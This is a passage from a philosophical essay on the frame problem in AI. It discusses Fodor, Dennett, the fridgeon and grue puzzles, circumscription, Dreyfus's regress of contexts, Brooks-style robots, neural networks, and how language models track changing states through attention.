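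Another model, MAC/FAC (for "many are called, few are chosen"), does much better. A crude, fast filter compares the current problem with every stored case, and a more careful process then compares the problem with the few that pass. Each comparison is independent, so enough parallel hardware can run them all at once. Finding an analogy among a million memories then takes about as long as comparing the problem with one of them. A third model, LISA, also searches memory in parallel but works out the details of the comparison step by step. Shanahan and Baars prefer it because it fits the workspace best and makes some of the same mistakes as people.

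This is a good answer to Fodor's claim about feasibility, at least for analogy. The search covers everything in memory and is still fast. The hardware must include a matcher for every stored case, but a brain with 100 billion neurons probably has room for a lot of matchers.

The workspace model is weaker at explaining how the right information wins. Shanahan and Baars mention one way to run the competition, in which each specialist rates its own relevance and the one with the highest rating enters the workspace. The elephant specialist can do this by measuring how much the blot looks like an elephant. But a specialist that holds the football results can't calculate their relevance to the question about beer until another specialist has contributed the fact about your friend's drinking. The workspace allows this, because broadcasting one fact can prompt the next, but it relies on the same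 chain of connections as the index did. If there is no such chain, or if a hundred specialists all respond to the word "friend", the model also needs to explain how specialists set their ratings.

In the brain-imaging experiments they cite, a word or picture that people consciously perceived produced activity across much of the brain, while one that people didn't consciously perceive mostly activated local areas. This supports the idea of a broadcast, but it doesn't show that what gets broadcast is usually relevant. So their claim that the workspace leaves the frame problem "dissolved" goes too far, although they have shown that Fodor was wrong to assume a slow central search.

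Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, gives language a similar role. In his account, sentences combine the outputs of different modules. A sentence generator produces suppositions, and the mind assesses them with principles it already uses to interpret other people's statements and decide whether to believe them. He also argues that such a system could be computationally feasible.

### Several problems of relevance

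By this point, "the frame problem" referred to several different questions, and a reply that worked for one could look like a failure when applied to another. In *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance* (2010), Richard Samuels argued for treating it as a group of related problems, and Chow's paper develops the idea. Besides McCarthy and Hayes's original problem, Chow discusses the problem of which beliefs to update when new information arrives. This is a special case of the general problem of working out what is relevant to a task. Chow divides the general problem into three.

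| Problem | Question | Do people solve it, according to Chow? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | How does a mind limit what it considers, so that it can finish in time? | Yes, with heuristics |
| Epistemological | How does a mind know what is relevant? | No |
| Representational | How does a mind organise what it knows, so that the right things are available when needed? | Yes, but we don't understand how |

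Fodor's fourth step depends on the computational problem. If no feasible process could draw on an unlimited range of beliefs, the mind couldn't be a classical computer. According to Chow, Samuels replies that a process doesn't have to be encapsulated to be feasible. It only has to use a limited amount of information each time, and that information can differ from one occasion to the next. Fodor had objected that going through everything was the only guaranteed way to judge relevance. In an earlier paper, Samuels answered that "guarantees are beside the point", since nobody supposes that people always judge relevance correctly. He added that people may well fail in just the cases where a computer would, when the answer depends on too many of their beliefs at once.

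By itself, this problem is too easy. Chow points out that you could solve it by always limiting what you consider to the top three items on your shopping list. That would be quick, but it would only help when you were shopping. A useful solution has to find things that help with the task at hand, which leads to the other two problems.

Chow thinks people don't solve the epistemological problem and mostly don't try to. Nearly anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else, and sometimes it takes years of research to find out. Before Newton, nobody knew that the motion of falling objects on Earth was relevant to the motion of the planets. People make a serious effort to leave nothing out only in activities like science, where a great deal depends on getting things right. So a computer's inability to solve this problem is no objection to the idea that the mind is a computer.

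But Chow uses two different standards here. At first, the epistemological problem is how a mind manages to consider *mostly* what is relevant. Later, Chow calls it unsolvable because nobody can be sure that nothing relevant has been *missed*. When you chose Granny's dinner, you met the first standard quite well, since everything you thought of had to do with her tastes, but you didn't meet the second at all. Chow has good reasons for saying that people can't be sure they have missed nothing, but they do often manage to think mainly of things that matter, and a theory of the mind should explain how.

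Chow assigns that job to the representational problem. If you are looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase with hundreds of books, and they are in order of author, you can go straight to Doyle. If they are arranged by type, you might see *Pride and Prejudice* and move on, then see *Murder on the Orient Express* and know that you are close. If they are in no order, no search method will do much better than luck. Similarly, according to Chow, heuristics can find useful information quickly only if memory is already organised to suit them.

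This view is also the closest to Dennett's question. He pointed out that we know trillions of things, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and that we can't have stored them all as separate sentences. He wrote that a "walking encyclopedia" would walk over a cliff, despite all it knew about cliffs and gravity, unless it could find the right facts at the right time.

Chow suggests that memory might be a network of linked files, in which activating one file partly activates others. Over time, the links would come to reflect how things are connected in the world. Chow calls this only a gesture towards a solution. It doesn't explain how the links adjust to the task, for example so that taking a cup from a cupboard brings tea to mind for someone making tea and the dusty shelf for someone who is cleaning. (Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the context would lead to an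 endless regress.)

None of the three problems shows that the mind isn't a computer. Fodor's argument required the computational problem to be impossible to solve, which work on indexing and parallel search makes hard to believe. It also required people to meet a standard of rationality that they don't meet. The representational problem is still an important gap in computational theories, which don't yet explain how useful facts come to mind, but Fodor gave no good reason to think researchers couldn't fill it.

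## Whether most things really stay the same

The logicians' default rules and STRIPS both assume that most actions leave most things as they were. In a 1973 paper, Patrick Hayes defended this as a fact about the world. He thought the world was fairly stable and that most events made only small, local changes. Hayes was looking for "laws of motion", rules for how the world changes from one situation to the next. He wanted to write down what a child playing with toy blocks knows, such as that moving one block has no effect on the others. Dietrich and Fields (1995) recount this example in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*.

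Fodor challenged the assumption in 1987. Some events change a great deal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bomb going off in a room. This does little to refute Hayes, because his claim was about most events and bombs are rare. Fodor's other objection is harder to dismiss. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at any time when his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so if facts about fridgeons count, flipping one switch changes a fact about every particle.

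According to Gryz, Fodor concluded that the frame problem is empty until we have the right ontology, that is, the right choice of objects and properties. Fodor saw the same difficulty in science. Scientists try to change as little of the old theory as possible when new data arrive, but nobody knows how to build a notation that respects this principle. Nobody knows which notation a robot should use either.

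### Counting changes in a kitchen

A small kitchen is enough to show the problem. It has a fridge that is on and ten cups in the cupboard. Someone switches off the fridge and touches nothing else.

Suppose we describe a kitchen in ordinary vocabulary, recording whether the fridge is on and whether each of ten cups is in the cupboard. Switching the fridge on or off changes one of these eleven facts. If we then call something a "fridge-cup" when it is a cup and the fridge is on, we add ten more facts, and switching the fridge on or off changes all ten.

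Another vocabulary avoids the objection that these ten facts only repeat the fact about the fridge. In it, a cup is "matched" if it is in the cupboard while the fridge is on, or out of the cupboard while the fridge is off. We record whether the fridge is on and whether each cup is matched, instead of whether each cup is in the cupboard.

| Facts recorded | Total | Changed by switching off the fridge |
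|---|---|---|
| Fridge on; each cup in the cupboard | 11 | 1 |
| The same, plus each cup a fridge-cup | 21 | 11 |
| Fridge on; each cup matched | 11 | 11 |

The first and last vocabularies can describe the same 2,048 possible states of the kitchen. If the fridge is on, the matched cups are the ones in the cupboard, and if it is off, they are the ones outside. But flipping the fridge's switch changes only one fact in the first vocabulary, while it changes every fact in the last.

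Fewer facts can also change in the matched vocabulary than in the ordinary one. Suppose someone switches off the fridge and takes out all the cups. In the ordinary vocabulary, all eleven facts change. In the matched vocabulary, only the fact about the fridge changes, because every cup is matched both before and after. So "most things stay the same" is neither true nor false until someone decides which facts to count.

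Hayes also said that changes are mostly local, which suggests a way to exclude fridgeons. A particle in another galaxy stops being a fridgeon although nothing near it has changed, so we could require a thing's properties to depend only on the thing itself. But this would also exclude many facts that a program needs. A house can change owners because of a signature in another city, and a parcel can stop being insured without anyone touching it.

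### What logic can do about fridgeons

Shanahan replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia that logic has no trouble representing the effect on fridgeons concisely. One formula is enough:

fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s)

The formula is the same length however many particles there are. A program doesn't have to store a list of fridgeons, because it can record that the fridge is on and work out whether something is a fridgeon if the question comes up.

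This is a good defence of the narrow solutions. The length of a successor state axiom depends on how many kinds of action affect a fluent, not on how many objects each action affects. Only a few kinds of action can turn a fridge on or off, so being a fridgeon is easy to describe. The logicians therefore need less than Hayes claimed to keep their axioms short. They need a vocabulary in which few kinds of action affect each fluent, even if some of those actions change a billion facts at once.

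But Shanahan accepts that Fodor's point was never about logic. The law of inertia is also meant to justify concluding that something stayed the same when the program has no information about it. The choice of vocabulary can seriously undermine that justification.

Suppose a program uses the matched vocabulary and has one effect axiom, that the fridge is off after it is switched off. By default, everything else persists, so all ten cups are still matched. But when the fridge is off, a matched cup is one outside the cupboard, so the program concludes that switching off the fridge has emptied the cupboard.

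If the program applies the default to both "matched" and "in the cupboard", the two conflict for every cup, much as in the Yale shooting problem. Either the cup stayed put and stopped being matched, or it stayed matched and left the cupboard. Ten cups give 1,024 possible histories, and set inclusion gives no reason to prefer one over another.

White's *The Frame Problem and the Semantics of Classical Proofs* describes a general result of this kind for circumscription. In ordinary logic, renaming or redefining the basic terms doesn't change which arguments are valid. Circumscription lacks this property because it minimises changes in whichever terms the designer treats as basic. At least for propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements, a suitable choice of basic terms can make circumscription produce any outcome that the axioms and the stated effects of the actions allow. Logicians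 had known for some time that the choice mattered, but most weren't worried by it. White thinks they should be, since "a great deal is being smuggled in under the choice of primitives".

A designer could repair the kitchen program by adding an axiom that switching the fridge on or off changes whether each cup is matched. With a complete list of effects, either vocabulary gives the right answer. But the designer knows to add this axiom only because they already know that cups stay where they are when someone switches off a fridge. With a good vocabulary, the default will usually still be right even if the designer leaves out an effect.

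Whether the law of inertia predicts correctly can depend on how we describe a situation, even when the properties are ordinary. A file of McCarthy's that contains VAL's abstract *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) also has an unsigned note about a ball rolling along a circular track. If we describe the ball as moving in a circle, the law predicts that it will keep moving in a circle after it reaches the end of the track, which is false. If we describe it as moving in a certain direction at a certain speed, the law correctly predicts that it will go straight on. The note calls the prediction "language dependent". It adds that a car does continue in a circle if the driver keeps the wheel turned, so describing the motion as circular gives the right prediction in that case.

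### Green and grue

Shanahan and Gryz both compare fridgeons with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced decades earlier. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after t. Every emerald anyone has examined so far has been green, and since t hasn't arrived, every one has also been grue. The puzzle is why we take this as evidence that emeralds will still be green after t, but not as equally good evidence that they will still be grue, and therefore blue.

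White explains why we can't call grue artificial just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" mean blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our word "green" as "grue before t or bleen after t", and could complain that *green* is the artificial one. The two pairs of definitions have the same form, so we can't use logic to choose between them.

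The matched cups follow the same pattern, with a fridge in place of a clock. Grue is also a problem for the law of inertia. Suppose t is midnight and an emerald is lying in a drawer. A program that treats green as a basic fluent will predict that the emerald is still green in the morning, but one that treats grue as basic will predict that it is still grue, and so that it has turned blue overnight although nobody touched it.

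White shows that the problem survives in Norman McCain and Hudson Turner's more refined logic, which requires every fact to have an explanation. An action explains its effects, and a fluent that keeps the same value from one moment to the next explains itself. If green is a fluent, an emerald that stays green needs no further explanation, and one that turns blue by itself has none. If grue is the fluent instead, an emerald that turns blue at t needs no further explanation, because it stays grue. White concludes that this logic reduces the frame problem to the grue paradox. The rest of the logic works, and the remaining task is to find fluents for which persistence really is an explanation.

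### What could make a vocabulary the right one

Goodman's own answer was that we should project "green" into the future because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used that word, or others that pick out the same things, in their predictions. In *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Dorst (2014) says that Goodman wanted to state which inductive inferences are acceptable, while most philosophers today want to know why they are. Dorst argues that the answer fails even on Goodman's terms, because facts about which predicates are entrenched are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature.

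Entrenchment is still a useful guide for someone building a robot, since words that people have relied on for centuries are a sensible place to start. But it doesn't explain why those words have worked, and it doesn't help with a new fluent, which has no record of use.

Others look for the answer in the world. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, because things that share them really resemble each other. This would exclude fridgeons, since a particle in your hand and one in another galaxy don't come to resemble each other when Fodor turns on his fridge. But a natural property may not be stable. Gryz points out that location is a perfectly natural property, and that an elementary particle's location changes even more often than whether it is a fridgeon.

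Gryz infers that choosing an ontology may just mean choosing the *relevant* properties within any reasonable one, which would turn Fodor's puzzle into Dennett's. Fodor encouraged this reading by describing the frame problem, in a passage Sperber and Wilson quote, as the problem of formalising the distinction between "kooky facts" and "computationally relevant ones". But relevance can't be the whole problem. The location of the cups is highly relevant to someone who wants tea, and the program with the matched vocabulary still predicts it wrongly because of that vocabulary.

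Another approach appeals to what would have happened if things had been different. Warren (2021) calls this a popular strategy and uses a version of grue in which an emerald is grue if it is green and observed or blue and unobserved. An observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it wouldn't have been grue. The same test works in the kitchen. If the fridge had been off, the cups would still have been in the cupboard, but they wouldn't have been matched.

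This test seems to pick out the right properties, but a program can't use it without already having the information that cups don't depend on fridges, which is the sort of fact frame axioms state.

According to White, most philosophers now think that the right basic terms are the ones that match how causes work in the world, or what the world is made of. On this view, basic terms should name things that persist unless something causes them to change. This is the most convincing answer, and it explains the ball and the car. The ball moved in a circle because the track kept pushing it inwards, and that push stops at the end of the track. The car's wheels are still turned, so the cause of its circular motion is still there.

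The law of inertia can't be a purely logical principle, because its success depends on facts about causes that somebody has to discover. A program could try to learn those facts from data, but the usual methods start with a list of variables that a person has chosen.

### Whether the frame problem is the problem of induction

If the law of inertia depends on knowledge of the world, the frame problem may be an old philosophical problem. James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the problem of induction and the frame problem are both about what justifies some inferences about the future rather than others, and wrote that "the second problem is an instance of the first". Hayes disputed this in a commentary in the same volume, and Fetzer replied to him there.

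One reason to side with Hayes is that he and McCarthy already knew that looking up a number doesn't make a telephone disappear. They wanted to express this, and thousands of facts like it, without writing them all out. Proving that they were justified in believing those facts wouldn't have reduced the number they had to write.

Dietrich and Fields make a distinction that helps to explain the disagreement. From outside the machine, the frame problem is the designer's, who has to find a good notation. From inside, it is the machine's, which has to revise its beliefs correctly and efficiently as it acts. They say that the inside version is equivalent to the problem scientists face when they confirm a hypothesis, since the robot and the scientist both have to decide which information bears on a hypothesis and which beliefs to revise once they accept it. (They are setting out Fodor's picture of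 the mind here, and go on to argue that no physical system could fit it.)

Dennett, however, was concerned with the inside version and still denied that it was the problem of induction. He could see why people had equated the two, since a robot needs good expectations to plan, and induction is about having good expectations of any future event, whether or not the robot causes it. He allowed that reducing one unsolved problem to another would be progress of a sort. But R1D1 could fail even with perfect probabilities, because the frame problem, as Dennett sees it, concerns how to represent knowledge so that an agent can use it. The difficulty is the same whether the knowledge is certain, probable or even false.

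Dennett's example refutes the claim that the two problems are identical, but it doesn't separate induction from Fodor's puzzle about fridgeons. Whatever vocabulary it used, a robot with the correct probabilities would never expect an emerald to turn blue at midnight or a cupboard to empty itself when someone switches off the fridge. Fetzer is therefore right about one part of the subject, the justification for assuming that a particular fluent persists. Finding the belief that matters is a separate problem, and a bad vocabulary makes it worse. If R1D1's vocabulary included fridgeons, it would have to work through a correct probability for every particle in the universe before it considered the bomb.

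## The view that stored sentences cause the problem

Dennett's robots store what they know as many separate facts, and R1D1 is too slow to find the one about the bomb. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the mistake was to build a robot like that. In his view, a person who walks into a room sees a chair to sit on and a door to leave by, rather than neutral facts that they must then sort by relevance. Dreyfus thought an agent that saw the world this way would have no frame problem, because it wouldn't have to pick out the relevant facts from a store.

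Dreyfus took the idea from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who studied how things appear to us in everyday experience. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) sets out Dreyfus's case in detail and looks for a machine that could work this way.

### The regress of contexts

A dusty shelf behind a cup matters to a robot that is cleaning but not to one that is making tea, so a designer might give the robot rules for recognising the context. But these rules have to look for certain features of the situation, and Dreyfus argued that which features matter depends on a wider context.

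Dreyfus's example is a program looking at a picture. To see two dots as eyes, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have distinguished features such as hair from shadows and highlights, and these features stand out as relevant only in a setting where faces are likely, such as a home. To recognise the home, it has to attend to the people and not the clouds, which requires a still wider context. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

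In Wheeler's reconstruction, the regress starts because the program's basic elements have no significance of their own. Heidegger observed that we first hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and that we need an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. Much of cognitive science assumes the reverse. In David Marr's theory of vision, the brain begins with the intensity of light at each point on the retina and works out the shapes of objects. This process doesn't determine what the objects are for, so a later process has to add that. If the later process also uses neutral rules, it needs more rules to determine when they apply.

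Dreyfus also argued that contexts have no clear edges. Wheeler's computer is for writing a paper, which is part of being an academic. But it is also for playing games, which involves negotiating with his son about how long he can play, and that leads to good parenting and football training on Saturdays. A program that had to describe the computer's context would end up describing much of its owner's life. Dreyfus's other argument was that sensitivity to context is a skill, a kind of know-how, and that no collection of facts adds up to a skill.

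A program could avoid the regress by making rough guesses about the face and the eyes at once and using each guess to correct the other, instead of having to find the face first. *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* proposes something similar for the frame problem, with an agent creating representations to suit the context through continual interaction between working memory, long-term memory and input from outside. Recognition can also begin with features that are useful almost everywhere. A phone camera, for example, finds faces without first working out whether the photograph shows a home.

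Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already objected to this style of argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, his reply to Dreyfus's earlier work. Papert wrote that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. The regress argument is open to the same criticism. The argument about skill has a similar gap, because a program contains procedures as well as facts stored as sentences. A chess program, for example, looks ahead by running a procedure.

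But the camera works because faces look much the same in every context. The reasons a cup or a football result is relevant vary far more, and Dreyfus was right that nobody had written rules to cover them.

### Success in small worlds

Dreyfus also had to explain why AI programs had done as well as they had. He answered that researchers had mostly worked in small artificial worlds, such as the table of blocks, and had treated real life as a messier version of them.

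In a closed domain like this, the designer can list everything that could matter in each context. If that makes the program too slow, the designer can add the law of inertia or a few rules of thumb about relevance. Wheeler says the frame problem is then "no more than a nuisance". Adding 1,000 more blocks would give the program more work, but it would still never have to handle anything relevant outside the list.

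This seems right as a point about evidence. If the designer has already picked out the relevant facts, the program's success can't show that the program can pick them out. This limitation also applies to some programs that deal with real things. The RCS Advisor dealt with a real spacecraft, but engineers had designed and documented its parts and connections. However, success in small worlds doesn't show that the same methods must fail in larger ones. Dreyfus relied on the regress for that claim.

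### Robots that keep looking

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots with no central model of the world. He built their control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, and none had to consult a complete description of the room.

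Such a robot keeps checking its surroundings instead of updating a record of them. If somebody moves a chair, the robot's sensors detect the chair in its new place, and the robot has no stored belief to correct. It needs no frame axioms because it doesn't try to prove what stayed the same.

Brooks's position was less extreme than its reputation suggests. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes a later clarification in which Brooks rejected explicit representations of goals and the representation schemes of traditional AI, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

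Wheeler's favourite example of this approach is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, so she only has to keep turning towards that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, link the eardrums to her movements, and their activity decays at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song. A song with the wrong rhythm doesn't produce the right movements. Irrelevant sounds therefore have no effect on where she goes, and she doesn't have to identify the song or judge its relevance before she moves.

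Dreyfus admired the break with central models, but he thought these robots sidestepped the frame problem. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he objects that they react to "fixed isolable features of the environment" and take no account of context or of changes in what matters. For example, a loudspeaker playing the right rhythm would attract the female cricket as well as a male would. Her mechanism gives her no way to treat the song differently when the situation changes, because evolution fixed what was relevant in advance, as the designer did in the world of blocks.

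Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, grants Brooks that a creature can control "a startling amount of intelligent activity" without reasoning, if its senses are tuned to the right properties, but argues that it can go only so far without concepts. Connecting the football result with the beer seems to lie beyond that limit, because you have to remember something about your friend that you had no use for when you learned it. Brooks's robots avoid the wide frame problem largely because they don't have that sort of knowledge.

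### Within a context and between contexts

Wheeler accepts part of Dreyfus's criticism and divides the frame problem in two. The "intra-context" problem is how a machine can act appropriately and flexibly within one context. The "inter-context" problem is how it can adapt to new contexts when there is no fixed number of them. Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's can solve the intra-context problem, but he finds it a mystery how any collection of them could solve the inter-context one.

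Dreyfus and Wheeler disagree about whether these mechanisms may use representations. Dreyfus held that any representational approach runs into the frame problem. Wheeler's counterexample is a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992, which heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. Its main visual system, modelled partly on a fly's eye, detects only motion, so it detects nothing when the robot stands still. As the robot moves, it builds a temporary map of the directions of obstacles. It then chooses the heading closest to the light that avoids every obstacle on the map.

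The map is a representation, but it contains only places to avoid, so the robot never has to decide which parts are relevant. Wheeler seems to be right here, because the problem comes from having to select from a large, general-purpose store, and a representation that serves only one task doesn't require that.

Wheeler suggests handling moves between contexts with systems whose many parts continuously affect one another, so that what each part does can change radically over time. Wheeler's examples are GasNets, small artificial neural networks. Besides sending signals along connections, a unit in a GasNet can release a simulated gas that spreads and changes how nearby units respond. The signals in turn affect the release of gas. Researchers used simulated evolution to design GasNets that controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Many of the successful networks had very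 few units but behaved in complex ways.

Wheeler calls the evidence that such systems could handle new contexts "far from decisive", but it is weaker than that. A robot evolved for a single homing task never has to notice that it should switch tasks, such as from making tea to cleaning. A network whose parts all affect one another can change its behaviour in many ways, most of them useless. Wheeler says that evolution or learning would have to tune it appropriately, but how they could do so is what needs explaining.

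### Freeman's attractors

Dreyfus preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described the brain in terms of attractors. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a system tends to settle into from many starting points, as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. In Freeman's account, experience changes the brain's attractors. When an animal learns to respond to a new smell, its brain's other activity patterns shift too, even those not directly related to that smell.

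On this account, a smell pushes an animal's brain into one of the patterns that past experience has formed, and the pattern prepares a response without the animal looking up what the smell means. Dreyfus thought this could explain what Merleau-Ponty had noticed about skill. When someone has learned their way around a city, what they have learned shows up in how the streets look to them, so they don't consult a list of facts about the streets. Similarly, he thought we switch between contexts because situations that mattered in the past stay at the edge of our awareness and can draw us towards them.

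This improves on the cricket, because learning changes what the animal responds to. It also shows how a lifetime of experience could affect a decision without a search. But it works best when the present resembles the past, and the football result may never have come up in connection with beer. For such cases, Dreyfus wrote that our familiarity with the world lets us "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that he doesn't explain how we figure this out, which was Fodor's question.

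### Meaning and form

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, blames the frame problem on a different assumption, that thinking is a kind of computation. She first restates it as the problem of designing a machine that uses information to competently handle the kinds of tasks an intelligent agent can perform reliably.

Miracchi argues that an agent responds to what things mean, while a computation responds only to their form. For example, if a colleague invites you to dinner, the rule is that you don't arrive empty-handed. The invitation might be spoken or written in many ways, and you might bring wine, flowers or a toy for your colleague's child. The same words might not be an invitation if your colleague is asking for advice on how to invite someone else. And a bottle of wine in your bag isn't a gift if you bought it for yourself. Miracchi sees no hope of capturing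 all this in a formal rule that connects particular sights and sounds with particular movements.

She argues that something is an invitation because of its relation to people and circumstances, whereas a computation can be described without mentioning anything outside the machine. She concludes that formal processes can imitate meaningful ones only in narrow, controlled conditions, which is why AI systems are brittle.

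The conclusion doesn't follow. When your colleague asks for advice on wording an invitation, you need some evidence, such as an earlier conversation or a tone of voice, to tell that you aren't being invited. Without it, you would make the same mistake as a machine. You can detect a difference only through your senses or your memory, and a program with the same evidence could use it too. The program doesn't need a separate rule for each wording or each gift, since many different inputs can put it into the same internal state, and that state can lead to many different actions. Language models now recognise invitations in wordings that nobody listed for them.

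The argument would also prove too much. A nerve cell responds to chemicals and electrical signals, not to dinner invitations, but people made of nerve cells do respond to invitations. Miracchi's own comparison with body temperature supports the same objection. An animal keeps its temperature steady through many mechanisms that compensate for one another, so we can't identify this ability with any one of them, but together they still produce it. So even if thinking isn't identical to computation, computations might produce it, or at least produce the same behaviour.

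Miracchi accepts that computation may be part of the explanation and is optimistic about building such machines. Her updated question is how to organise a machine's computations, body and surroundings so that the whole system responds to what is relevant in meaning. She recommends starting with simple robots. She and her colleagues have analysed legged robots that use what the ground offers them without explicitly representing it.

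That is a reasonable research programme, but the design question she starts from is much broader than the frame problem. A robot could know what to bring to dinner and still drop the bottle. Dropping it would count against the robot on her test of competence, even though the robot had no trouble with persistence or relevance.

### Whether neural networks escape

If stored sentences cause the frame problem, a neural network might seem to avoid it, because a network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its units. A single memory can be spread over many connections that also help to store other memories.

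In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) reported claims that networks could easily manage the frame problem, even though classical programs couldn't solve it. They considered whether networks could provide "intrinsic" representations, which have the same built-in constraints as the things they represent. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, moving the model cup also moves the model spoon inside it, without anyone having to write a rule about spoons. They thought that the distributed memories of networks looked promising for this, but doubted that networks could hold and process large amounts of complexly structured information. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for networks than for classical programs.

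The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Samuels's 2010 paper on cognitive relevance for the view that the problem arguably arises for networks too. In *Achilles’ heel of cognitive science*, Billing (2011) makes the milder claim that the frame problem and three related criticisms of symbolic AI apply "to some extent" to many network models.

Haselager and Van Rappard's doubt about scale is much less convincing today. They were writing about the small networks of the 1990s, whereas current language models handle long computer programs and mathematical proofs, which are among the most complexly structured kinds of information. But a network can store a great deal and still fail to use the right part of it. Replacing sentences with connection strengths removes the list that R1D1 had to search, but it doesn't guarantee that the fact about the bomb will affect what the robot does.

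Dreyfus's argument still has defenders. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, the philosopher Jack Reynolds (2024) directs it against predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Reynolds thinks the frame problem is a difficulty for computational views of the mind in general, and that parts of it seem even more acute for predictive processing. A brain that works by prediction still has to determine which of its expectations are relevant to the present situation.

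## Whether language models solve the problem or bypass it

The neural networks that most people use today are large language models, which write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Suppose we give one this text:

> The spoon is in the cup. The cup is in the cupboard. The teapot is on the table. The robot puts the cup in the sink. Where is the spoon?

Current models easily answer that the spoon is in the sink and the teapot is on the table. The STRIPS record still listed the spoon in the cupboard. The logicians needed a frame default and a one-way rule about containers to infer that it had moved, but nobody gave the language models either one.

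### How attention handles the spoon

The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. The step that matters most here is attention, which lets the vector for one token take in information from others. Each layer multiplies every vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Loosely, a token's query represents what it needs from the rest of the text, its key represents what it has to offer, and its value is what it passes on. If the queries, keys and values are the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the length of a key, the formula is:

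Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For a single query q, the model multiplies q by each key kᵢ to get a score, sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d. The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the model is about to answer and there are only three tokens to weigh. "Sink" scores 3, "cupboard" scores 1 and "table" scores 0. The weights are then about 84%, 11% and 4%, so most of the information comes from "sink".

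The sentence about the sink doesn't mention the spoon, so the model needs at least two steps. In one layer, attention can add to the vector for "spoon" the information that the spoon is in the cup. In a later layer, a query computed from that vector can match the sentence about moving the cup. Real models run many attention operations in parallel across dozens of layers, so the actual computation is rarely this simple.

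The model never applies a frame axiom or updates a database. The sentence that gives the cup's location as the cupboard is still in the text after the robot has moved the cup. In a standard language model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the model can't go back and correct the old sentence and can only give it less weight later. Nothing has to carry the teapot's location forward, because the text contains only one sentence about it. STRIPS kept a current record of the world, whereas the language model works out the current state from the text each time a question comes up.

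Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, found some evidence for this picture in two Qwen3.5 models. The models read long conversations in which a late remark made an earlier one out of date. When a question followed, it attended clearly to both remarks, but the late remark attended only weakly to the early one. This suggests that the models did little to reconcile the two until somebody asked. (Attention weights don't prove what a model did with the information, as Chao and colleagues acknowledge.)

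### The route that the 1969 paper rejected

The matrices start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly each time to make the correct token more probable. If somebody in a story carries a tray into the garden and then drinks from a glass that was on it, the story is a little easier to predict for a model that treats the glass as having moved with the tray. The model's behaviour comes from a vast number of these adjustments, without anyone writing a rule about trays. Companies then train it further on instructions and tasks.

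McCarthy and Hayes considered the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence will continue, and rejected it for two reasons. One was that our knowledge of the world divides into many aspects that interact only weakly. A machine that received experience as one undivided sequence would first have to work out how to encode it, which they thought harder than anything researchers working on sequence prediction were prepared to attempt. The other was that people can't use their knowledge to predict exact sequences. Someone watching a football game predicts that a tired team will start to fumble, not every play of light and shadow.

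Language models show that McCarthy and Hayes were wrong to dismiss sequence prediction, but their objection about encoding was a good one. Language models got around it by starting from text, where people had already done much of the encoding. "The team is getting tired" is a possible next sentence, and it is at the level McCarthy and Hayes wanted. Text also uses a vocabulary that people have found useful for centuries. It mentions cups and cupboards often and fridgeons very rarely, so a model that learns from it gets a reasonable answer to Fodor's puzzle without anyone having solved it.

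The football objection still applies to some uses of prediction. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue against training models to predict exactly what a search engine or a computer terminal will return. These outputs are hard to predict because they depend on changing web pages and the state of the machine, and an agent that can run the real tool gains little from predicting them.

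In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes also criticized attempts to evolve programs by randomly changing their code, objecting that no small change to the code corresponds to learning a new fact. Much the same is true of a language model's weights. Adding a single fact to them cleanly is difficult, so people usually put the fact in the text the model reads.

### Solved, bypassed or moved

The argument that language models have *solved* the frame problem is that they handle situations nobody listed. Dennett quotes McCarthy's story about someone who is given the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle and suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. Told that there is no bridge, this person proposes a helicopter, and later objects that the boat might leak. McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that would rule out such possibilities without listing them all. A current language model gives the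 ordinary solution, and if we add that there is a good bridge upstream, it sends everyone over the bridge.

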